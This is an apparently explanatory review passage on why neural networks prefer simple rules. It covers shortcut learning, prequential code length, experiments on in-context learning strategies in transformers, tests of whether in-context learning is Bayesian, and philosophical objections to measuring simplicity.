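| 75% | 0.81 | 1,100 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 3,100 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 11,100 |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 79,000 |

A network can therefore keep relying on a shortcut with rare exceptions even when the dataset is very large. A shortcut that is 99.9% accurate has only about 79 exceptions in 79,000 examples, and each one adds about 10 bits to the shortcut's total.

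An ideal learner would switch abruptly to the accurate rule. Thirty examples past the crossover at 3,000, the description using the accurate rule is 9 bits shorter on average, which makes that rule about 500 times as probable under a prior of 2^(−L). In a real dataset, chance variation in the number of exceptions would typically move the crossover by about 170 examples in either direction.

### What researchers already knew about shortcuts

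*Shortcut learning in deep neural networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) describes shortcuts as a general problem. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) gives the example of image networks that classify objects by texture. Sagawa et al. (2020) introduced another example, a task in which a network has to tell water birds from land birds. Most water birds in the training photographs appear against water, so a network that uses only the background does well on those photographs but misclassifies water birds on land.

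Also in 2020, Shah and co-authors found that networks can ignore a complex feature even when it predicts the labels as well as a simple one does. The crossover formula accounts for this. Its denominator is zero when both features waste the same number of bits per example, so no amount of data makes up for the complex feature's extra length.

Hermann and Lampinen found something similar with images that same year, as *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes. When two image features were equally predictive, networks mostly represented the one that a linear classifier could read more easily from the untrained network. Networks sometimes even relied on a less predictive feature because its relationship to the labels was linear. The formula also allows this if the dataset is smaller than the crossover.

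These explanations came after the results. To test the formula on new cases, researchers have to measure L before they know which feature the network will use.

### Measuring complexity by the speed of learning

To measure L, Marty and colleagues use the prequential code length, the number of bits needed to encode the labels when a model trained on the earlier items predicts each new one:

L_preq = sum of −log2 p_i(y_i | x_i) over i = 1 to N

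Here p_i is the network after training on the first i − 1 examples. Alice and Bob both have the images, and they agree in advance on the architecture, the training procedure and the random seed. Alice encodes the first label using the untrained network's predictions. Bob decodes it, both of them train on it, and Alice encodes the second label using the new predictions. By the end, Bob can train the same final network as Alice without receiving any weights. If the predictions came from exact Bayesian averaging, the total code length would be −log2 of the marginal likelihood.

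In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) used the prequential code with an eight-layer convolutional network to send the 60,000 MNIST training labels in 4,100 bits, or about 0.07 bits per label. Sending the labels without a model takes 199,000 bits, and sending a trained network's weights at full precision took more than 8.6 million bits, not counting the labels. To save computing time, they retrained the network only at intervals and encoded the labels in blocks. No code can compress random labels like this, even though networks can memorise them perfectly.

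The prequential total covers both the labels and what the network has learned about them. To isolate the second part, Marty and colleagues subtract the loss the network would have had if it had made its final predictions from the start. The remainder, or excess, is the area between the learning curve and its final level. A network that guesses on the first 20 yes-or-no labels and then predicts perfectly has an excess of 20 bits, while one that guesses on 2,000 labels before it finds the rule has an excess of 2,000 bits. On this measure, a concept is simple if the network can learn it from few examples. Parity has a very short program, but it would count as complex for the networks that failed to learn it from half of the Boolean table.

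The excess also depends on which final loss the researcher subtracts. For a network that has memorised 1,000 random yes-or-no labels, the prequential total is about 1,000 bits.

- Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, subtract the final loss on the training labels. This is zero here, so the whole 1,000 bits count as complexity.
- Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the loss on new data. If the network predicts new labels at 50–50, this is 1 bit per label, and the excess is zero. It can even be negative if long training makes the predictions on new data worse.

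The loss on new data is the better reference for predicting which of two features a network will rely on, because it leaves out memorised labels that carry no information about either feature. Marty and colleagues use the loss on unseen images for this purpose.

Blier and Ollivier interpreted the excess as information stored in the weights, but the prequential code describes the labels and contains no separate description of the weights. Yang and colleagues prove that, for their version, the excess is on average at least as large as the description length of the trained weights under a code that gives short descriptions to weights this training procedure often produces. The proof requires that the network fit the training labels well and that its weights not almost uniquely identify those labels. It therefore doesn't cover networks that underfit or memorise heavily, and nobody can check the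 condition directly in a real network.

In 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the excess had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test loss. Part of this correlation follows from how the excess is defined. The code scores each block of images before the network trains on it, so the excess per image is an average gap between the loss on unseen images and the final training loss.

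Prequential coding can also exaggerate complexity. Large networks often make confident mistakes when they have been trained on only a few examples, and those mistakes stay in the total code length. One of Blier and Ollivier's CIFAR-10 networks predicted new labels better than chance after 1,000 images, but its total code length did not fall below that of random guessing until 5,000.

### Digits with colours and watermarks

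Marty and colleagues tested the crossover prediction with handwritten digits. A network had to decide whether each digit was 5 or more, and the images contained up to three cues:

- **Shape.** The digit determines the label, except where the researchers flipped some labels at random.
- **Colour.** Each image belongs to one of two environments. In the first, images labelled "below 5" are green and the others red. In the second, the colours are reversed.
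- **Watermark.** The last column of pixels contains one of a fixed set of random patterns. Each environment has its own set, so a network that has learned the patterns can identify the environment and then read the label from the colour.

In one set-up, colour competed with shape. In the other, shape competed with the watermark.

| | Colour or shape | Shape or watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Division of images between environments | 75% and 25% | 50% and 50% |
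| Labels flipped at random | None | 15% |
| Watermark patterns | None | 50 per environment |
| Best accuracy with the simpler cue | 75% (colour) | 85% (shape) |
| Best accuracy with the more complex cue | 100% (shape) | 100% (watermark and colour) |
| Bits per image wasted by the simpler cue | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The watermark's colour can predict the recorded label more accurately than the digit's shape because the colour matches that label even when the researchers have flipped it. The shape doesn't indicate which labels were flipped.

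Marty and colleagues obtained a candidate predictor for each cue by shuffling all the other cues, so that only that cue could help, and training networks on datasets of increasing size. They calculated the predictor's description length from the learning curve, then measured its loss per example on images with the original mixture of cues. They also included less complex, less accurate predictors from earlier points on each curve, such as one that recognises only the rough shapes of digits. For each dataset size, they predicted that a network would rely on the feature used by the candidate with the lowest sum of description length and total loss over the dataset.

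The researchers separately trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, on the original images, where the cues competed. To measure how much a network relied on a cue, they shuffled that cue among the test images and recorded the fall in accuracy. The observed switch is the dataset size at which shuffling one cue starts to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other.

In the first set-up, networks relied on colour when they had few images and on shape when they had many. In the second, they relied on shape most at intermediate dataset sizes and moved to the watermarks with more data, which is undesirable if the goal is to recognise digits. Marty and colleagues repeated the comparison with different amounts of noise in the cues and with 1 to 100 watermark patterns per environment. Across these versions, the predicted switch points were close to the observed ones, with a correlation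 of 0.976.

The switches also moved in the directions that the formula implies. When colour predicted the label less well, networks turned to shape earlier. When the researchers flipped more labels, which makes shape less reliable, networks turned to the watermarks earlier. More watermark patterns delayed that switch, because the network had more to learn before the patterns became useful. (One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction for this last effect, but it conflicts with the paper's text and with the formula, where a longer rule can only delay the switch.)

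### When more data makes a network less reliable

Collecting more data, the usual advice for avoiding shortcuts, works in the first set-up, where the cue that holds in new conditions is also the more predictive one. More varied data can also help. With a 60–40 split between environments instead of 75–25, relying on colour would take 0.97 extra bits per image instead of 0.81, so the crossover would come sooner.

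In the second set-up, more data from the same two environments leads the network to stop using the digit's shape, which is the robust cue. In a third environment, the watermarks would be unfamiliar, so the network would have no basis for interpreting the colours. A test on images from the original source would not reveal this problem, because accuracy there can rise from 85% towards 100% as the network stops using shape.

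Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the amount of training data could therefore act as a kind of regularisation, because complex but unreliable cues would not be worth learning. There may be a range of dataset sizes that is large enough to rule out simple shortcuts and small enough to exclude the complex ones. But this range may not exist, because if the complex cue becomes worth learning before the robust one does, the network can go straight from one unreliable feature to another. Each set-up tested only one boundary, so the experiment doesn't show the same network moving from colour to shape and then to watermarks.

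Finding the range in practice would also require knowing the cues in advance. The researchers could isolate colour, shape and watermark because they had put these cues in the data themselves. For photographs of birds, someone would first have to suspect that the network relies on the background, then build a dataset in which only the background predicts the label.

### How independent the prediction is

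The correlation of 0.976 is impressive partly because the predictions have no parameters fitted to the networks trained with competing cues. But the complexity scores come from the same kind of network, trained in the same way. If this network needs several thousand images to learn digit shapes when shape is the only cue, it is not very surprising that it needs a similar number to rely on shape when colour is also available.

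Competition between the features could have delayed the switch well beyond the point predicted from separate learning curves. Once a network has reduced its loss by using colour, the remaining errors may be too small to make it learn shape. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* describes a theoretical account of this kind by Pezeshki and co-authors, in which training captures only some of the predictive features and misses others. The close match between the predicted and observed switch points suggests that competition had little effect in these small networks.

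This supports the trade-off between complexity and fit, where complexity means how hard a feature is for this network to learn. It is not evidence for a universal measure such as Kolmogorov complexity. Predictions for a different architecture would require new learning curves. Marty and colleagues used only small networks because each point on a curve requires training another network from scratch.

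The candidates also use separate features, whereas real networks blend them. Marty and colleagues observed gradual transitions around the predicted switch points, and the coding argument also supports blending. If a partly trained network can predict the label from shape with 90% accuracy, encoding each label takes 0.47 bits. Adding a colour cue that is right 75% of the time lowers this to 0.40 bits. If the colour rule takes 20 bits to describe, including it shortens the total code after about 300 images. An ideal compressor would therefore keep using colour for a while after it had started to use shape. To predict how much a network relies on each feature near the switch, the theory would need candidates that combine features.

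### Features a network has learned but does not use

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the better feature. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) summarises work by Izmailov and co-authors, who found that ordinary training produces useful features even when the data contain spurious correlations (associations with the label that do not hold in general). Retraining only the last layer reduced the effect of those correlations more than specialised training methods did. This complicates the compression account, which gives no reason for a learner to encode a feature it barely uses. It also means that a test of which features a network relies on can miss much of what the network has learned.

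The learning rate also influences which feature a network relies on. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that training with higher learning rates makes networks less dependent on spurious correlations and easier to compress. Marty and colleagues used a single learning rate. Because prequential code length depends on the training procedure, their method could in principle include this effect, but someone would have to measure the learning curves again at each learning rate.

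Related evidence comes from language models. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) used probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to compare the description lengths of spurious and intended features. In the small GPT-2 model, the spurious feature's description ranged from about a fifth as long as the intended one's to more than five times as long, depending on the task. The paper reports that fine-tuning with rewards favours the features that are easier to extract. How easy a feature is to extract already reflects what the model learned from earlier text, so the same cue could be easy for one model to extract and hard for another.

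## Which rule a transformer applies to examples in its prompt

The networks that switched from colour to shape learned each concept by changing their weights. Through in-context learning, a trained language model can also learn a concept from a few examples in its prompt (its input text) without changing its weights. The network acquires a strategy for using examples during training, and when it later reads a prompt, it applies a rule that fits the examples there. Researchers have tried to explain both which strategy it acquires and which rule it applies by a trade-off between complexity and fit.

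Language models are transformers, networks that read a sequence and predict each item from the items before it. Nobody can list all the tasks in the text that a commercial model learns from, so many experiments train small transformers on artificial sequences, each from one of D tasks. The trained network might recognise which of the D tasks a new sequence belongs to, or infer the task from the sequence alone, which would also work for tasks it has never seen.

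### Recalling old tasks or inferring new ones

The simplest example comes from Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. Each task is an urn of balls in m colours, mixed in fixed proportions. The researchers draw D urns at random, with all proportions equally likely. For each training sequence, they pick one of these urns and draw balls from it, putting each ball back before the next draw. The transformer has to predict the next colour.

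The memorising predictor is a Bayesian learner whose prior gives each of the D training urns a probability of 1/D and every other urn a probability of zero. It works out how probable each urn is after the balls drawn so far, then averages the urns' colour proportions using these probabilities as weights. The generalising predictor is a Bayesian learner whose prior covers all possible urns. After n balls, of which n_k had colour k, it predicts:

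P(next ball has colour k) = (n_k + 1) / (n + m)

(The paper prints the length of the sequence as the denominator, but the probabilities add up to 1 only with n + m.)

Suppose training used two urns of red and blue balls, one 20% red and the other 70% red. A new urn then produces 19 red balls and one blue. The memorising predictor assigns almost all its probability to the 70% urn, so it gives the next ball a 70% chance of being red, and more red balls would not raise this. The generalising predictor gives it a 20/22 chance, or 91%.

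Wurgaft and colleagues also used linear regression and classification. In regression, each task is a list of coefficients that turns an input into a noisy output. The memorising predictor averages the D lists from training, and the generalising one is ridge regression, which fits coefficients to the examples while keeping the coefficients small. In classification, the memorising predictor gives an item the label it had in training, whatever the prompt contains, while the generalising one copies the label of the most similar items in the prompt.

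In 2023, Raventós and co-authors had already trained transformers on regression and found that those trained on few tasks ended up close to the memorising predictor, while those trained on many ended up close to ridge regression. Singh and co-authors had also found that a network can show transient generalisation, in which it first handles new tasks well, then gradually comes to rely on what it has memorised.

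Neither pattern follows from the training loss alone. For any finite D, the memorising predictor has the lowest possible expected loss on the training sequences, so minimising the loss does not explain why a network would pass through a generalising stage.

### A race between evidence and complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a Bayesian choice between the two predictors, M for memorising and G for generalising:

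log [P(M | data) / P(G | data)] = log [P(data | M) / P(data | G)] + log [P(M) / P(G)]

The first term on the right is the evidence from training. Let ΔL be the average loss of G on training sequences minus that of M. An ideal Bayesian learner would gain evidence ΔL for M from each sequence, or N × ΔL from N sequences. Networks use their data less efficiently, and their loss typically approaches its final level as a power of the training time. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that the remaining loss after n steps is proportional to n^(−α). Adding this up over N steps gives a total proportional to N^(1−α), which they use as the effective number of observations. With α = 0.5, a hundred times as much training provides only ten times as much evidence. The derivation treats the scaling constant γ as the same for both predictors, although its definition contains the predictor's own loss.

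The second term is the prior. It gives a predictor Q the probability 2^(−K(Q)^β), where K(Q) is the length of the shortest program for Q and β adjusts how strongly program length counts. Together, the two terms give:

log odds of M against G = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK^β

Here ΔK^β is shorthand for ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β), the difference between the two complexities after raising each to the power β.

To estimate K, the researchers wrote each predictor as a short Python program, removed comments and unnecessary spaces, and bundled it with any data it needed. They compressed the bundle with four standard compressors and took the smallest result. The memorising predictor's K grows with D because it needs a table of all D urns, which the generalising predictor does not.

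The prior odds against M depend heavily on the exponent β. Suppose K is 20,000 bits for M and 5,000 for G. With β = 1, the odds are 2^15,000 to 1, which no realistic amount of training would overcome. With β = 0.5, they fall to about 2^71 to 1, and ΔK^β is 49 nats.

Early in training, the complexity term dominates and G is more probable. As N grows, the evidence term catches up. The two are equal at:

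N* = (ΔK^β / (γΔL))^(1/(1−α))

With α = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so doubling the complexity term quadruples the time before the switch. If γ = 1 and ΔL = 0.1, the switch comes after 250,000 steps when the complexity term is 50 and after a million when it is 100. With α = 0 and β = γ = 1, the equation becomes the crossover formula that Marty and colleagues used for shortcuts, except for the unit of information.

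Adding tasks delays the switch by lengthening the table that M needs and by shrinking ΔL. ΔL shrinks because a large enough collection of training urns resembles the set of all urns. The model therefore accounts for both earlier patterns. With few tasks, the network memorises almost at once, and with a moderate number it generalises for a while first. With very many, the switch may require more training than is practical, so the network appears to generalise permanently.

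### How well the formula fits

The formula gives the posterior probability of each predictor. The model's forecast for the next item is the average of the two predictors' forecasts, weighted by these probabilities. Wurgaft and colleagues compared the model with real transformers on 72 maps. Each map is for one combination of task, sequence length, dimension and network width, and covers many points during 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks. They fitted α, β and γ for each map on 80% of the points and kept the rest for testing.

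| Task | Match with the transformer's predictions | Correlation between the posterior for M and the transformer's position between G and M |
|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | 0.97 (rank correlation) | 0.99 |
| Linear regression | 0.97 (R²) | 0.99 |
| Classification | 0.92 (agreement) | 0.98 |

The formula uses only three parameters for 11 training runs, and all three are necessary. Without β, it penalised memorising far too heavily, and without α, it predicted the switch to memorising much too early. But the held-out points came from the same grid as the fitted ones, so success on them mostly shows that the formula interpolates well.

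The predicted delay is a better test, because the formula implies that the switch time rises faster than the number of tasks, D. The researchers checked this with urns, training for up to 10 million steps and lowering the learning rate as training went on. The switch time did rise faster than D, but the two longest runs moved towards memorising more slowly than predicted. With a constant learning rate, some networks also levelled off before they had fully memorised, which is inconsistent with the formula. Lowering the rate brought them closer to the predicted curve, but in regression this worked with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000.

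Wider networks memorised more. The model reproduces this with a lower β, which fell exponentially as width increased. The researchers suggest that larger models may penalise complexity less. But the theory didn't specify beforehand how β depends on width, so nobody could have used it to predict how a wider network would behave without first training at least a few.

The program-length estimates also failed in one group of experiments. In classification with 16-dimensional items, transformers trained on few items memorised them quickly, although the two predictors' programs compress to about the same size. To restore the fit, Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the generalising program's size by five in those three conditions. Copying a label from a similar item takes only a few lines of Python, but it is apparently much harder for a transformer than storing a handful of labels. K measured in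 Python is therefore an unreliable guide to what is simple for a transformer, and the researchers list this among the main weaknesses of their account.

The model can predict when a network will move from G to M, but researchers have to identify those two candidate strategies first. A different task may have more than two plausible strategies. Park and co-authors found four in transformers trained on a finite set of Markov chains (sequences in which each item depends only on the few before it). The formula also doesn't apply at the very start of training, where it would imply that an untrained network generalises perfectly.

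*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that the two candidates are not just the researchers' choice. Carroll and colleagues trained transformers with 2.65 million weights on between 1 and 32,768 regression tasks, or on an unlimited supply of them. They then looked for the main directions in which the networks' outputs varied during training, without using either predictor in the analysis. The second most important direction corresponded to the difference between memorising and ridge regression. With a moderate number of tasks, the networks' outputs curved towards ridge regression on their way to the memorising predictor. However, the first two directions together explained only 27.5% of the variation in the outputs.

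### The same trade-off with other measures

Carroll and colleagues explain the detour with the learning coefficient λ instead of program length. Ridge regression has a higher loss but, on their account, a lower λ, so a Bayesian learner would prefer it at first and abandon it later. They report that estimates of λ in their transformers support this. The theory fits this case better than it fits grokking, where the training set stays the same, because every training step here uses new sequences and a longer run therefore means more data.

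In Watanabe's formula, the evidence grows in proportion to n and the complexity penalty grows with log n, whereas in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula the evidence grows more slowly and the penalty is fixed. In the earlier example of Watanabe's formula, where the switch came at about 9,100 examples, doubling the difference in λ would move it to about 19,800, slightly more than twice as many. In the other formula, with α = 0.5, doubling the penalty makes the switch come four times as late. Wurgaft and colleagues note that λ depends on the architecture and that nobody can calculate it directly for an idealised predictor, so Carroll and colleagues' account remains qualitative.

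*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2024) takes a different approach, based on prequential code length. A transformer predicts each item from the items before it, so the sum of its losses over a sequence is exactly the sequence's prequential code length. The network isn't retrained between items, because its internal activity after i items serves as a model fitted to those items. Training a transformer to predict the next item over many datasets therefore trains it to fit models that predict well from few examples. Elmoznino and colleagues argue that such models must be simple as well as accurate, since a learner that fitted needlessly complex models would need more examples to predict well.

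This argument explains why a network might favour simple rules for the examples in its prompt. It explains less about transient generalisation. To recover a dataset D from its prequential code, the receiver also needs the learning algorithm T, so the full bound is:

K(D) ≤ L_preq(D; T) + K(T)

The next-item loss contains only the first term on the right. With a finite set of training tasks, the memorising predictor has the smaller L_preq, and its long table of tasks adds only to K(T). Elmoznino and colleagues rely on a variety of training tasks to stop the learner from memorising. If the variety is limited, something other than the loss has to keep K(T) low for a while, and their theorem doesn't identify it. Wurgaft and colleagues build a preference for low complexity into their model's prior, but the model doesn't explain where that preference comes from.

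### Simple and complex rules for the same prompt

The second choice comes after training, when several rules may fit the examples in one prompt. For *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025), Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues trained transformers on an equal mixture of order-1 and order-3 Markov chains. In an order-1 chain, the probabilities for the next symbol depend on the last symbol, and in an order-3 chain they depend on the last three. Any order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain that ignores the two earlier symbols, so a transformer could use order-3 statistics for both kinds.

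The trained networks predicted from the frequencies of symbol pairs when given a sequence from a new order-1 chain, and from the frequencies of four-symbol groups when the sequence came from a new order-3 chain. Deora and colleagues explain this by the marginal likelihood. With three symbols, an order-1 chain has 6 free probabilities and an order-3 chain has 54. The order-3 family spreads its prior over far more possible sequences, so it gives a typical order-1 sequence a lower probability.

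Training favoured this preference because half of the training sequences came from order-1 chains, and using order-3 statistics to predict them would have given a higher loss. The result shows that a transformer can learn to apply the Occam factor within a prompt, but it isn't evidence that transformers favour simple rules regardless of their training data.

For language models trained on ordinary text, the experimenters don't know the training prior, so the tests are less direct. In the 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, each prompt defined a made-up word, "bnik", through 20 labelled examples. One example might say that there are 15 apples and Alice has 10 of them, so she has bnik of the apples. The researchers measured a concept's complexity by the number of operators in its shortest formula, so "less than 5" has one and "between 5 and 10" has three. Average accuracy fell from 90% on concepts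 with one operator to 74% on concepts with five for Qwen2-72B, and from 83% to 66% for Gemma-2-9B.

Across the four models, the correlations between complexity and accuracy ranged from −0.85 to −0.96. Each was calculated from only five averages, one per level of complexity, and the correlation for Qwen2-72B was not statistically significant. A model could also find the right rule and still lose accuracy by misapplying it, especially if the rule is long. Like Feldman's experiments with people, the study measured how hard concepts are and did not test which concept a learner chooses when several fit the examples.

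Deora and colleagues gave GPT-4 prompts in which the inputs were strings of bits and two rules fitted every example: copy the first bit, or take the majority of the second, fourth and fifth bits. GPT-4 consistently followed the first rule. This fits a preference for shorter formulas, because copying a bit takes one literal, while a majority of three (the type IV category of Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins) takes five. But a single pair of rules is not enough to distinguish formula length from other explanations. Copying a bit in a fixed position may be easy for a transformer, or common in its training text, for reasons unrelated to formula length.

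### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

Raventós and co-authors called the generalising behaviour in their experiments "non-Bayesian" because their networks had trained on a finite set of tasks, and the Bayesian answer for that set is the memorising predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that which predictor is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. Ridge regression, the generalising predictor, is the Bayesian answer for the distribution that the tasks came from, and a learner with a strong enough prior for simple strategies could rationally prefer it.

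Both descriptions are correct, but the reply broadens what counts as "Bayesian". Many behaviours are optimal under some prior, so calling a behaviour Bayesian is informative only if researchers fix the prior beforehand or show that a few fitted parameters account for many cases. Wurgaft and colleagues took the second approach.

The two groups also disagree about the effect of further training. Raventós and co-authors reported that, above a certain number of tasks, it only brings the network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues say this is false. In their runs with 256 and 512 regression tasks, the network kept approaching both predictors, but it approached the memorising one faster. This is compatible with the measurements of Raventós and co-authors, who tracked only the distance to ridge regression. Predicting that these networks would eventually turn away from ridge regression,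 as those with 64 tasks did, means extrapolating from the trend.

Another kind of test doesn't require knowing the prior. If the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian learner's predictions must have the martingale property, which means that its current prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing one more example. After three red balls and one blue, the generalising predictor for two colours gives red a probability of 2/3. If the next ball is red, this rises to 5/7, and if it is blue, it falls to 4/7. The average, 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7, is again 2/3. Falck, Wang and Holmes apply this idea to language models in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024). A clear violation would rule out every prior, at least for data whose order doesn't matter. Passing the test would not establish which prior the model has, or therefore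 which rule it favours.

Small transformers can come very close to exact Bayesian updating when researchers control the training data. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained transformers on sequences that reveal a random one-to-one mapping between 20 inputs and 20 outputs, one pair at a time. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 such mappings and training used only 100,000, so memorising them would not help. After 12 pairs, eight outputs remain, and the Bayesian answer is a probability of 1/8 for each, or 3 bits of uncertainty. On this task and another that required tracking a hidden state, the transformers' uncertainty was within about a thousandth of a bit of the exact value. Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim to filtering and elimination, not choosing between models in general. All the remaining hypotheses in the mapping task are equally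 probable, so it can't reveal a preference for simple ones.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, made numerical predictions without fitting anything to the transformers. They trained transformers on sequences that each had new hidden parameters, and calculated what a Bayesian predictor with the correct prior would do. In one family of sequences, every token stands for a pair of symbols, and each symbol follows its own independent Markov chain. They then tested the transformer on sequences with scrambled token labels, so that the two parts were no longer independent. A Bayesian predictor that still assumes independence can never fully learn the pattern in such a sequence. In one version of the test, its loss should settle 2.237 bits per token above that of a predictor that knows the source. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayesian predictor's calculated loss was 2.299 bits per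 token above that baseline, and the transformer's loss was 2.309 above.

This is stronger evidence than a good fit on familiar data, because the prior correctly predicted how badly the transformer would do on sequences that violate it. But the experimenters' prior predicted behaviour well only for networks with enough capacity and training to learn it. In a harder version, the pairing of labels and symbols changes with every sequence. Two-layer transformers had an extra loss of 0.143 and 0.134 bits in two runs, close to the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian predictor that doesn't account for the pairs. Eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.040 bits, compared with 0.038 for the predictor that does.

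Matching predictions may not be enough to identify a transformer's beliefs. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) describes a regression problem with two coefficients and a single example, where two different priors lead to the same best guess of 0.5 for each coefficient. One posterior has a single peak and the other does not, but both give the same average prediction for a new input. Comparing average predictions, as several of the regression studies did, cannot distinguish these posteriors.

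They instead have the transformer continue a sequence many times. For a coin that has landed heads in 5 of 32 tosses, they generate many long continuations and record the share of heads in each completed sequence. The spread of these shares approximates the network's posterior over the coin's bias, and starting from an empty prompt gives its prior. Both closely matched the exact posterior and prior in their coin experiment. Aswadi and colleagues report that the effect of the number of tasks and transient generalisation also appear when they measure posteriors this way, so neither finding depends only on comparing predictions. The method assumes that the order of the generated items carries no information (or, for Markov chains, that only the transitions matter).

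These controlled results don't imply that a language model trained on ordinary text will update like a Bayesian on an arbitrary task. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma-2 9B on flight recommendations. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred, so it can gradually infer how much the user cares about price, stops, duration and departure time. Before any training on the task, its recommendations matched those of an ideal Bayesian assistant at close to the chance rate of one in three. The match rate was 69% after training on the users' true choices, and 84% after training instead on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, which are sometimes wrong.

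Tsvilodub and colleagues also used probes to estimate each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity. They fed these beliefs into an explicit Bayesian calculation and found that the model trained on true choices held more information about the user than its recommendations reflected. Even a correct account of the posterior would not have been enough to predict that model's choices.

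## What counts as simple, and how earlier training changes it

Program length in Python did not reliably predict what was simple for Wurgaft and colleagues' transformers. Some philosophers have long objected that every language has this problem, because no concept is simple in itself.

### Why any concept can be short

The objection begins with the fact that description length is relative to a language, so a concept has no length until someone names one.

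Every concept has a short description in some language. For example, we can fill in a table of 128 labels by coin tosses, then add a single word for that table to the language. The table then has a one-word description, and the descriptions of other concepts are barely longer.

The third premise is that the examples don't determine which language to use, since all the competing rules fit them equally well. If so, the claim that learners prefer simple concepts is compatible with any result, because whatever concept a learner acquires, someone can afterwards choose a language in which that concept is the shortest available.

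The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the problem with an invented colour word. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but an emerald that stays in the ground until 2050 is grue only if it is blue.

"Green" seems simpler to us because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. A community whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" swaps the two colours, would define "green" as "grue if first examined before 2050, and otherwise bleen". That definition is as long as our definition of "grue" and mentions the same date.

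Engineers can produce the same reversal in a neural network by changing how they encode the inputs. Among Mingard and colleagues' random networks with five features, "the fourth and fifth features match" never appeared, although it scored as no more complex than "the fourth feature is present". Suppose an engineer keeps the items and the network the same but replaces the fourth input with one that records whether the old fourth and fifth features match. The matching rule now depends on a single input, so random networks compute it exactly as often as they used to compute "the fourth feature is present". The old fourth feature is present when the new fourth input matches the fifth, so "the old fourth feature is present" is now the rare rule.

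Sterkenburg puts the objection in its most general form. Any probability distribution over concepts corresponds to a code in which more probable concepts have shorter names. Every Bayesian learner therefore prefers concepts that have short names in some code, even one that strongly prefers a particular coin-toss table.

However, changing the language cannot give every concept a short description. In any language, at most one in 2^28 of the concepts over seven features can have a description shorter than 100 bits. A claim that a learner concentrates its prior on a tiny share of concepts is therefore meaningful in any language, but identifying those concepts requires specifying the language.

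### How large the constant can be

The usual defence of Kolmogorov complexity is the invariance theorem. Let A and B be two universal programming languages, meaning that each can run any program. Someone can write an interpreter for B in A, which allows A to run any program written in B. If the interpreter takes c bits, then for every object x:

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

An interpreter in the other direction gives the same inequality with A and B exchanged. The two complexities therefore differ by at most a constant that depends on the languages but not on x.

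The constant matters little for large objects, but it can determine which of two small concepts counts as simpler. If both interpreters take 500 bits, the complexity of an object that needs a million bits can change by at most 0.05%. But suppose two rules take 5 and 12 bits in A, so a prior of 2^(−K) favours the first by 128 to 1. The theorem would still allow B to describe the first rule in 505 bits and the second in 2, and the prior would then favour the second by 2^503 to 1. Any function of seven yes-or-no features fits in a table of 128 bits, so a 500-bit constant puts no useful limit on how differently two languages can rank these functions.

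The effect of language choice on complexity also depends on whether we choose the languages or the object first. Sterkenburg points out that if we fix two languages and then look at longer and longer sequences, the complexity per symbol converges to the same value in both. But if we fix the sequence first, we can choose two languages whose complexities for it differ by any amount. The second case applies when we predict what a learner will infer from a few examples, because the competing concepts are already fixed.

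Two learners could disagree even with convergence per symbol. Two versions of Solomonoff's prior based on different universal languages can assign very different probabilities to the same sequence, and on some sequences their predictions never come to agree.

### No-free-lunch theorems and structured data

The no-free-lunch theorems raise a related problem for the claim that simplicity helps a learner find the right concept. Averaged over all possible targets, a learner gets 50% of unseen yes-or-no labels right whether it prefers short rules or long ones.

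In 2024, Goldblum and co-authors replied that this average gives almost all its weight to problems that never come up, because nearly all possible targets look random, whereas real data tend to be highly structured. They argued that neural networks are also biased toward structured data, meaning data of low Kolmogorov complexity, and that one general-purpose learner can therefore do well on many kinds of problem.

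The reply is persuasive about the average, since nobody expects the labels on photographs to look like coin tosses. But low Kolmogorov complexity alone doesn't make data easy for a particular learner. Sterkenburg uses an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 to show that any predictor a computer can run will fail on some sequence with a short program. Each symbol in that sequence is a 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability of at most one half, and a 0 otherwise.

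The predictor never gives the correct symbol more than a 50% chance, so it loses at least one bit per symbol. Yet the predictor's code and this simple loop together form a program that prints the whole sequence. If that program takes 100,000 bits, it compresses a billion symbols to 0.01% of their length, while the predictor cannot compress them at all. The same construction works for a neural network that keeps training as the sequence continues. These sequences show that a network can predict data well only if the data are simple in a sense that fits that particular network, but they are contrived, so they do not refute the claim that real data suit neural networks.

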